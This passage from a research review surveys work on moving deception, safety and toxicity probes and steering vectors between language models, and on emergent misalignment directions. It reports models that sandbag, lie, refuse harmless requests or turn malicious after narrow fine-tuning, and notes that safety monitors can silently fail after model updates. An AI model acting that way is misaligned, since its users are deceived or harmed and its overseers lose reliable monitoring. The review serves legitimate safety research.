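Bakker and Louizos also used the first 128 tokens to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. Probes moved from other models scored 0.78, against 0.82 for probes fitted on the target model. Some of this success may come from the difficulty of the problem, which can be judged from the problem alone. When the target was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the moved probes scored 0.52, while a newly fitted probe scored 0.79, so the signal was present but the moved probes did not detect it.

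To test whether a deception probe detects information private to the model, researchers need cases in which the transcript does not reveal the lie. *Telling FIBS* constructs some by asking a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and keeping the question only if the model always gives the same answer. A hint then pushes the model towards a different answer. If the model switches, its answer conflicts with its apparent belief, but the transcript alone would not reveal this. The same answer from another model might be sincere. Moving a probe between models on cases like these would be a much better test of whether the models share a signal of deception.

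### Lies in three small models

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the most striking transfer of a deception probe between model families. Nyoma used relative representations, with 48 neutral prompts as anchors, to move probes among Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, which have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The data were honest and false answers about 24 facts from geography, science and history. Nyoma got the false answers by telling the model to play a role in a story where the fact was different. The average AUROC over the six ordered pairs of models was 0.933, with a range of 0.87 to 0.98.

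Nyoma had already noticed, when working with a single model, that every request for a lie used the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the template. To test this across model families, Nyoma added a second kind of prompt, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC was 0.821 when both the model family and the kind of prompt changed.

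Nyoma concludes from this that the signal is not an artefact of the template. The result rules out a probe that recognises only the wording of one template. But both kinds of prompt tell the model to deceive someone, so the probe could still be detecting the instruction. One control in Jayabahu makes this plausible. The experimenter inserted responses that stated no value, so none was a lie, and probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

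Length is another possible confound, because the lying prompts were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer to and from Phi-3 failed or reversed. The AUROC of the Qwen probe on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, so the probe ranked almost every padded honest prompt as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma suspects that the filler affects Phi-3 unusually strongly but considers the question unresolved.

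The study used 24 facts and three small models that were instructed to lie. It shows that these models represent something about the prompts in compatible ways, but does not establish that this is deception. Adding the direction to Qwen's internal state did not make it tell coherent lies.

### From a base model to its successors

A probe can be used on a new model without a map between the two models' representations if the new model is derived from the old one, because the new model starts with the same coordinates. This is why Tsatsos could reuse base-model probes on their successors with little loss, even though the safety direction had turned. The safety direction was not specially protected, since in the distilled models it turned about as much as 38 directions built in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How".

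Tsatsos also tested the probes on a second set of prompts, none of which were used in training. The set had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful, both from the OR-Bench benchmark, and 500 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the four base-model probes flagged each kind at their default threshold.

| Kind of prompt | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59% to 81% |
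| Harmless but alarming | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary instruction | 0% to 3% |

The probes seem to respond partly to the appearance of harm, judging by a comparison with the best text-only classifier. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, that classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73, far below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On the OR-Bench prompts it reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so the weakest probe barely beat it. The OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, which may have mislabeled borderline prompts.

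When Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. Their AUROC on this set changed by at most 0.042, so distillation seems to have raised the scores without changing their order much. A company that checked only the AUROC could conclude that its filter still worked after the update, then find it blocking many more legitimate requests.

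Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a far worse outcome for frozen safety classifiers. They trained toxicity classifiers on two small Qwen models' vectors for online comments, then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the vectors. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50 when the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03 in each coordinate. Anyone monitoring only the classifiers' confidence could have missed the failure, because average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

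The noise typically turned the vectors by about 31 degrees, much more than the roughly one degree that Sahoo and colleagues give for a standard deviation of 0.02. Their vectors had a length of 1 and 896 coordinates, so by their own formula the noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6.

Real updates can turn vectors this far with much less damage than independent noise causes. Tsatsos reports cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between a prompt's vector before and after distillation, which correspond to turns of 16 to 38 degrees. A real update tends to move similar texts in similar ways, which can keep the classes apart, while independent noise moves every text differently and can obscure the difference between the classes.

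Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates. They also report a collapse when they added one fixed vector to every text's vector. The collapse is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on a classifier's confidence after an update, but it is poor evidence about how often updates break classifiers. Duan's tests are more informative because they used real updates, and they found that damage was common after fine-tuning but rare after quantization.

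### New situations within one model

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a deception probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on the same model in three other settings. Two involved insider trading, and the third involved *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

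The role-playing probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes fitted on each new setting reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's vectors contained the information needed to classify the examples. The direction the role-playing probe had learned worked for role-play but only partly for the other settings.

To see whether a better direction existed, Yoo and Skapars broke the role-playing data into *principal components*, the directions along which its vectors vary most. For each new setting, they used its labels to search for the components that helped most, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing data. With about 14 components, the AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.83. On the harder of the insider-trading sets, it rose from 0.706 to 0.93.

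The components that carried over were not the ones that mattered most to the original probe. Searching for the components that carry over requires labels from the new setting, which a developer may not have, so the researchers also used a language model to describe each component and predict whether it would generalise. Choosing components this way recovered most of the improvement on the harder insider-trading set but only a quarter of it on sandbagging, where the AUROC reached 0.66.

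Deception may not be a single property that one probe can detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. They recommend that organisations decide which types of deception concern them and use a probe suited to each.

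Bakker and Louizos directly compare changing the model with changing the situation. They trained probes for unsafe responses on BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, and on Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They then changed the model, the dataset or both. The table shows the probes' AUROCs averaged over the two datasets, with source probes chosen without labels from the target model.

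| | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Another model | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Changing the dataset lowered scores about twice as much as changing the model. When both changed, probes trained on BeaverTails scored only 0.65 on Toxic-chat, while probes trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.80 on BeaverTails. Bakker and Louizos found that the real conversations lay further from the curated anchors than the curated prompts did from the conversational anchors, so the curated anchors may have described the conversations poorly. Testing a probe on ten models with the same curated prompts would not reveal this weakness.

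## Whether a signal found in several models does the same work in each

A probe reads a model's internal state without changing it, so even a perfect AUROC cannot show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Two models may both represent a request's harmfulness while only one uses that representation to produce its answer.

### Information a model does not use

Suppose two models, P and Q, each store a film review's sentiment, +1 or −1, in both coordinates of a two-dimensional representation. P's later layers set the logit of the word "good" to three times the first coordinate, and Q's set it to three times the second.

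| Change to the representation | Change in P's logit | Change in Q's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to the first coordinate | +6 | 0 |
| Add 2 to the second coordinate | 0 | +6 |

P and Q represent every review identically and give the same outputs. Their CKA is 1, and any probe fitted on one works just as well on the other. We can find out that they rely on different coordinates only by intervening, which means changing the internal state and letting the model continue from there.

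Real models can carry a lot of unused information. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so details of the text can survive to the final layer even if no later step depends on them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require. To test whether a model uses a property, the paper proposes removing it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task.

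*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) sets out the two usual interventions. To remove a direction d of length one, researchers subtract each representation's component along it, measured from the average representation μ. To steer, they add a multiple of a vector v:

removal: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

steering: h′ = h + αv

Removing the direction tests whether the model depends on it, and steering along the direction tests whether the model's later layers respond to it. A model that also holds the same information elsewhere may respond to steering but change little when the direction is removed.

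Any large enough change to a model's internal states will change its output, so researchers repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size. This control is lenient because a random direction may barely affect the few directions that matter. In 4,096 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) also tests random directions drawn from the eight directions along which the model's states vary most, and vectors built from the same paired examples as the real one but with the sign of each pair's difference chosen at random.

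These controls can overturn a result. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour between model families, and counted an effect as specific only if every control produced an effect less than half as large. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* that the mapped direction did change behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

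A direction can also be easy to read but have almost no effect on the model's behavior. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) fitted a direction that indicates which source of information has authority, using questions about states, and tested it on questions about countries, then did the reverse. AUROC was at least 0.995 both ways, but intervening with the direction barely changed which source the model followed.

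Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that one truth probe on Gemma-2-9B combined information the model used with information it didn't. They broke the probe's direction into features, using a second network that rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of 16,384. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on only the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order was the same each time.

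Removing the correctness signal that Usama and Chang's models shared likewise changed few answers. Switching off a single attention head could change 43% to 63% of answers in some models, so the answers were not simply hard to change.

### Directions for reading and for steering

An intervention may fail only because the researchers pushed in the wrong direction. Suppose a representation's first coordinate is sentiment plus length and its second is length alone. The best probe for sentiment is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the length. But adding (1, −1) to a representation raises its sentiment by 2 and lowers its length by 1. If positive and negative reviews are equally long on average, the difference between their mean representations points along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) changes only sentiment, so it is a better direction for steering, even though it is a worse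 probe because length also affects its scores.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested directions ranging from a probe adjusted for such correlations to the plain difference of means, and set the steering strength of each so that all disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

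How a probe is fitted also matters. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes were 85 to 90 degrees from directions trained to work in interventions. Probes with a penalty on large weights were 26 to 29 degrees from those directions when the researchers chose the penalty by testing interventions. A team that steers with an unpenalised probe and sees no effect has learned little about whether the model uses the property. Steering with a difference of means can also fail. Nyoma used one for deception, and adding it produced no coherent lies.

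### Steering vectors that work in another model

If a vector from one model steers another in the same way, the two models probably share more than information. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between models of different widths. Their map uses the *unembedding vectors*, which a model compares with its final representation to score each possible next token. If u(t) is token t's unembedding vector in the source model and u′(t) is its vector in the target, they fit a matrix A that minimises

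the sum over 100,000 tokens of ‖A u(t) − u′(t)‖²

They then add αAv to the target's internal state, where v is the source model's steering vector.

The last layer shows why this might work. Adding v there raises token t's logit in the source model by v · u(t). Adding Av raises it in the target by Av · u′(t), which is about Av · Au(t). If A preserves inner products, as a rotation does, Av · Au(t) equals v · u(t). The method therefore depends on the two models arranging their unembedding vectors similarly. The argument is looser for earlier layers, because only part of the added vector reaches the last layer unchanged.

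Lee and colleagues moved vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and from the 1B and 8B versions to the 3B. The vectors were for behaviours such as sycophancy, survival instinct and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals). They measured how likely the receiving model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour. They also moved toxicity vectors among four sizes of GPT-2, and subtracted them while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. In most cases a moved vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector.

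Every transfer was between models of the same family with the same tokenizer, and Lee and colleagues assume that the models' training data overlap heavily. They compared steering with a transferred vector to no steering and to steering with the target model's own vector, but not to steering with a random vector of equal size. This omission matters most for toxicity, because steering that damages the text could also make it less toxic. The tokens closest to one transferred toxicity vector included insults, which suggests that the vector kept some of its meaning, but they also included strings of punctuation.

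Transfer can be uneven even within a model family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2 to change the language of the model's replies. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

Armstrong and colleagues tested eleven models from five families, using random directions as controls. One of their directions makes a model decline harmless requests when added. They moved this direction from one model to another with a map fitted on ordinary questions. On average, it had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction, while random directions had at most 1%. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels, to the data used to fit the map, the figure rose to 102%. It was the same whether the two models came from the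 same family or different ones.

The 102% is weaker evidence than the 54% that the models already corresponded. Fitting a map on harmful and harmless prompts captures how the target's states differ between them, which is nearly how one would calculate the target's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one could rebuild this direction in the target from the same prompts. The map behind the 54% was fitted on ordinary questions, which provide little information about that difference.

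For the same reason, a weak result may be caused by a poor map. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on neutral text and used them to move probes and steering vectors between three models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This could mean the models are more alike in how they represent truthfulness and sentiment than in how they act on them. But the maps fitted the true and false answers and the reviews less well than neutral text, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

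The most detailed evidence for shared function concerns ordinary words. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated for each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. For 56 pairs of language models from different families, they fitted a rotation between the two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They also measured the effects on words other than the target, since pushing a model towards "dog" should raise its tendency to produce "puppy" more than "carburetor". At middle layers, the effects of a rotated vector on about 2,500 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the effects of the second model's own vector for the same target word. A rotation fitted on mismatched words gave no positive correlation.

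Murphy and Brostow also moved word vectors into image classifiers trained without any text. The vectors raised the score of the matching class in all 437 pairs of models. Shared documents cannot explain this result. However, the average effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of it also went to related classes. They conjecture that models may recover the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world.

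### Moving a whole internal state

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried to transfer everything a model represents about a question between models, not just a single activation direction. The study used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three process text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 used in the study processes it in both directions.

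A small neural network learned to convert one model's middle-layer state into another's. For 20 new questions, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether each converted state was closest to the target model's own state for the same question. For three pairs of left-to-right models, 45% to 50% of the converted states were, compared with 5% expected by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the rate was 5%, the same as chance.

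The next test inserted converted states into the target model while it completed the prompt "Answer:". A trial succeeded if the model's representation of the resulting text was closest to its representation of the original question. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the state for a different question.

| Source and target | Converted state | State for a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
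| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed a significant effect (p = 0.047 after correction), which came from seven successes in 30 trials. Even then, the model rarely answered the question. For example, after receiving the state for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have.

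The two failures show that a good match between states does not guarantee an effect on behaviour. They are weaker evidence that Mistral works differently from the other models, because Cárdenas Piepereit did not insert Mistral's own states to check whether the procedure can work on Mistral.

Cárdenas Piepereit declines to say whether the similarity between the models comes from shared statistics in their training data or from a deeper convergence. Words linked by topic had similar representations in most of the models, but synonyms consistently had similar representations only in Mistral. This fits the idea that models mainly learn which words occur together. The left-to-right models also resembled one another more than they resembled FLAN-T5 when compared using CKA, which suggests that architecture may matter. But architecture tends to go with particular kinds of training, and the neighbour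 measure did not show the same division, so the comparison of four models could not establish whether architecture was responsible.

### Equal accuracy with different representations

Models can also perform equally well and still differ internally. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

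In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both at 97% or higher. At that point, their average CKA over two layers was still only 0.86. In a longer run with five pairs, average CKA was 0.81 after 50,000 shared training steps, so the difference in representations was not fading. The difference also appeared when the two early tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, so it did not depend on learning different digits first.

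Mutlu then trained new linear classifiers on the two networks' representations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, accuracy differed between the networks by 0.09 points on average. The networks therefore contained nearly the same information about the digits, arranged differently.

The networks in a pair were equally accurate but did not behave identically. After 50,000 steps they disagreed on 2.9% of images, close to the sum of their error rates (3.2%), so they mostly made different mistakes. The experiment also has no pairs that differ only trivially, such as in the order of a few early examples, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is specific to the order of the tasks. Without interventions, a lower CKA does not show that two networks work differently. Encoder C in the toy example had a CKA of only 0.39 with encoder A because one axis was longer, and a later layer could undo that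 by using a smaller weight.

### Common information and common mechanism

Whether two models share a mechanism therefore depends on what happens in both kinds of test.

| Reading | Intervention | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| New probes work on both models | None | Both contain information that predicts the label, possibly a nuisance feature |
| A moved probe works | None | They also arrange this information in corresponding ways |
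| Probes work on both | Steering and removal do no more than the controls | Common information, with no sign that either model uses it |
| Probes work on both | Each model's own vector steers it, but moved vectors fail | Both respond to the property, perhaps by different mechanisms, unless the map is at fault |
| A moved probe works | A moved vector has the same effects as the target's own, and controls do not | The later layers of both respond in the same way |
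| A moved probe works | Moved vectors steer, and removing the direction changes ordinary outputs in both | A common mechanism |

Murphy and Brostow's results for everyday words fit the fifth row. The toxicity vectors would also fit it, but only within one model family, if they had outperformed a random control. Nyoma's deception signal fits the second row at most, because steering failed.

A common mechanism would still leave its origin open, since both models could have learned it from the same teacher.

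## Whether emergent misalignment follows one direction whatever the training data

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, but researchers who study emergent misalignment choose the harmful data themselves. This lets them train copies of one model on different harmful datasets and compare the resulting directions.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that several harmful datasets produced nearly the same misalignment direction. If every harmful dataset produced that direction, a company could check all fine-tuned versions of its model with one probe. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tried a wider range of data and found some directions that were nearly perpendicular.

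### How narrow training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone cannot explain it.

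Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked two fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to finish a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun. But of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

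Training on bad advice seems to cause more emergent misalignment than training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set produced more misalignment than insecure code. Most later studies of the internal mechanism behind emergent misalignment have used advice data.

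### Extracting a direction

One way to find a misalignment direction is to compare a fine-tuned model's internal states on good and bad answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They ran both answers through the model, averaged its vectors over the tokens of each answer, and calculated

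v = average over prompts of (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

This is again a difference of means, here between two classes of answers. Haseeb and Tahir warn that v may also encode differences in content or style. If the misaligned answers are blunter, for example, part of v will represent bluntness.

Another way to find a direction is to give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and subtract the original's average vector from the fine-tuned model's. The difference includes everything fine-tuning changed, harmful or not. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* used this method on models trained on insecure code, and measured misalignment by how often code appeared in answers to non-coding questions. A direction that makes code appear less often in these answers may control code-writing rather than misalignment.

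### The case for one direction

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice. According to Nadaf, the cosines between the copies' misalignment directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, but two random directions would be almost perpendicular, so chance cannot explain the match.

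The directions also affected behaviour. Nadaf reports that removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer reduced them to 4%. Soligo and colleagues then removed the same direction from two other models, which differed in their training data and fine-tuning method. Misalignment fell by 90% in one and 78% in the other, which suggests that the models share a mechanism.

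Haseeb and Tahir found that the agreement extends to individual attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect. However, this test used only nine prompts, and the medical model had written all the answers used to extract the three directions, which may have made the rankings more alike.

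The widest range of data comes from Wang and colleagues, who broke GPT-4o's internal states into 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned version they examined, including those trained on insecure code. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour.

### The same comparison with code

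Datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice differ in subject but share a format in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. Li and colleagues tested whether the format mattered by changing the format of the data but not its content. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect their eligibility to donate blood, and the assistant wrongly says they must wait six months. In the code version, the same facts become inputs to a function. Li and colleagues also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it can cause emergent misalignment although it contains nothing harmful.

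They extracted directions from versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The table compares the direction from bad medical advice with those from other datasets.

| Dataset compared with medical advice | What differs | Model | Average cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | Subject | Olmo | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Aesthetic preferences | Subject | Qwen | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
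| The same medical advice as code | Format | Qwen | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Insecure code | Subject and format | Olmo | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Aesthetic preferences as code | Subject and format | Qwen | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Li and colleagues reproduced the original agreement in the first two rows, where the cosines are high, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the low ones. The Qwen rows are the most informative because the direction from medical advice was closer to the direction from opinions about music than to the direction from the same medical advice written as code.

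They next removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled it, to 15.28%. Anyone who relied on the convergence claim and removed the code direction to fix this model would therefore have made it worse.

Removing the direction can increase misalignment in the medical model if the direction was offsetting it. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is m · h, where h is its internal state and m is a fixed vector. Removing a unit vector d from h changes this tendency by −(h · d)(m · d), which is positive when h · d and m · d have opposite signs. But none of the three reported conditions removes a random direction, so the increase might also have come from disturbing the model in general.

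The low cosines have other possible explanations too. Training on code-format data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the same content as advice or chat. With fewer misaligned answers to average, the estimated direction would be noisier. If noise made up half the squared length of each estimate, two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of only about 0.5. Noise could account for much of the fall to 0.46, but it would not easily produce cosines that are negative at every layer. A code-trained model's direction may also partly encode a tendency to answer in code, which would lower its cosine with the advice directions even if the models had the same misaligned tendencies.

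### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they took 822 user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded each prompt's vector at its last token and measured its cosine distance from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model, collected its answers, and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil each was from 0 to 100.

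Prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more evil answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such trend (−0.07), so the prompts near the training data were not simply ones that any model answers badly.

The figure of −0.73 describes groups of up to 20 prompts, sorted by distance, and not individual prompts. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation that distance does not explain. In a simple linear model, a correlation of r for single prompts becomes

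r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

for groups of 20, so a correlation of only −0.23 would grow to about −0.73. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the pattern appeared at many layers. Distance may therefore be a good guide to which kinds of prompt are at risk and a poor guide to any particular one.

Open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer and tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets, which could produce part of the correlation with distance. They did not lie closer to insecure code, where the correlation was also strong.

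In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide separate support. They used a model's representations of individual questions before harmful fine-tuning to predict its average alignment score on each question afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Because the method fitted weights to many directions, this result shows that a question's representation matters but not that distance is the reason. More directly, they found that the more a question's representation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to shift them.

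### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf argues that harmful fine-tuning uses a small set of directions, already in the model, that represent what kind of person is writing. Nadaf extracted these directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model generated a neutral response to a question, then processed that response under two instructions, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as careful and helpful. The response was identical both times, so the difference between the model's vectors reflected the description of the writer, not the wording of the response.

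For each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. Together they span a four-dimensional *subspace*, the set of all vectors that can be made by combining them. Two such subspaces are compared by the average squared cosine of the angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.51 across pairs of fields, compared with 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random subspaces. The least similar pair, medicine and code, had an overlap of 0.48. The overlap between fields was higher for writing style (0.80), but the combined persona directions had an overlap of only 0.18 with the combined style directions, so the persona subspace was not just another measure of style.

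Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding the leading persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned while the text remained coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misaligned answers at those strengths.

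These results show that the subspace can cause misalignment and that removing the subspace during training can prevent it. But removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, giving reckless financial advice, so Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed misalignment or the ability to adopt any bad character. The random subspace may also have been too lenient a control, as random directions often are. Removing the persona subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other directions may also contribute.

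All this evidence comes from one model, and it is weaker for code than for advice. Code was one of the four fields used to find the subspace, but the removal test used financial advice. Fine-tuning the same model on insecure code produced only 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, no more than training on the educational version. Nadaf also reports that separately fine-tuned models shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, but those were again the medical, financial and sports models.

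### Whether the two accounts conflict

A shared subspace does not require a shared direction. Suppose three coordinates represent a malicious persona, an adviser's manner and a programmer's manner. Fine-tuning might shift three copies of a model as follows.

| Training data | Persona | Adviser | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bad financial advice | 1 | 3 | 0 |
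| Insecure code | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The two advice models have a cosine of 1 with each other, but each has a cosine of only 0.1 with the code model. Yet all three acquired the same persona, and blocking any shift along the first coordinate would keep all three from acquiring it. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found the same persona feature after both code and advice training, even though the directions in Olmo are nearly perpendicular.

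In this example, removing the medical direction from the financial model removes that model's whole shift, including the persona, even though nine-tenths of the direction's squared length comes from the adviser's manner. The original interventions therefore could not show whether the direction mainly represents misalignment, since a direction can transfer between two advice models even if it mostly represents something else.

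The persona may also have several dimensions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four. But of the three features that most strongly caused misalignment in Gemma 2, one led to declarations of megalomania, another to rigid rules about gender, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. Two fine-tuned models could therefore both become misaligned through different combinations of such features.

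Behaviour varies similarly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different rates of each kind. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences, but the overall rate clearly leaves out much about how a model misbehaves.

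The two accounts do disagree about what a persona explains. Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They instructed four original models to act evil and found no consistent relationship between distance and evilness, unlike in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence against a persona that operates equally on all prompts, but weaker evidence against one that fine-tuning activates more strongly on prompts like the training data. Their contrast also fits Olmo poorly, because its correlation was about the same when instructed to be evil (−0.66) as when fine-tuned on insecure code (−0.65).

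### The range of an invariance claim

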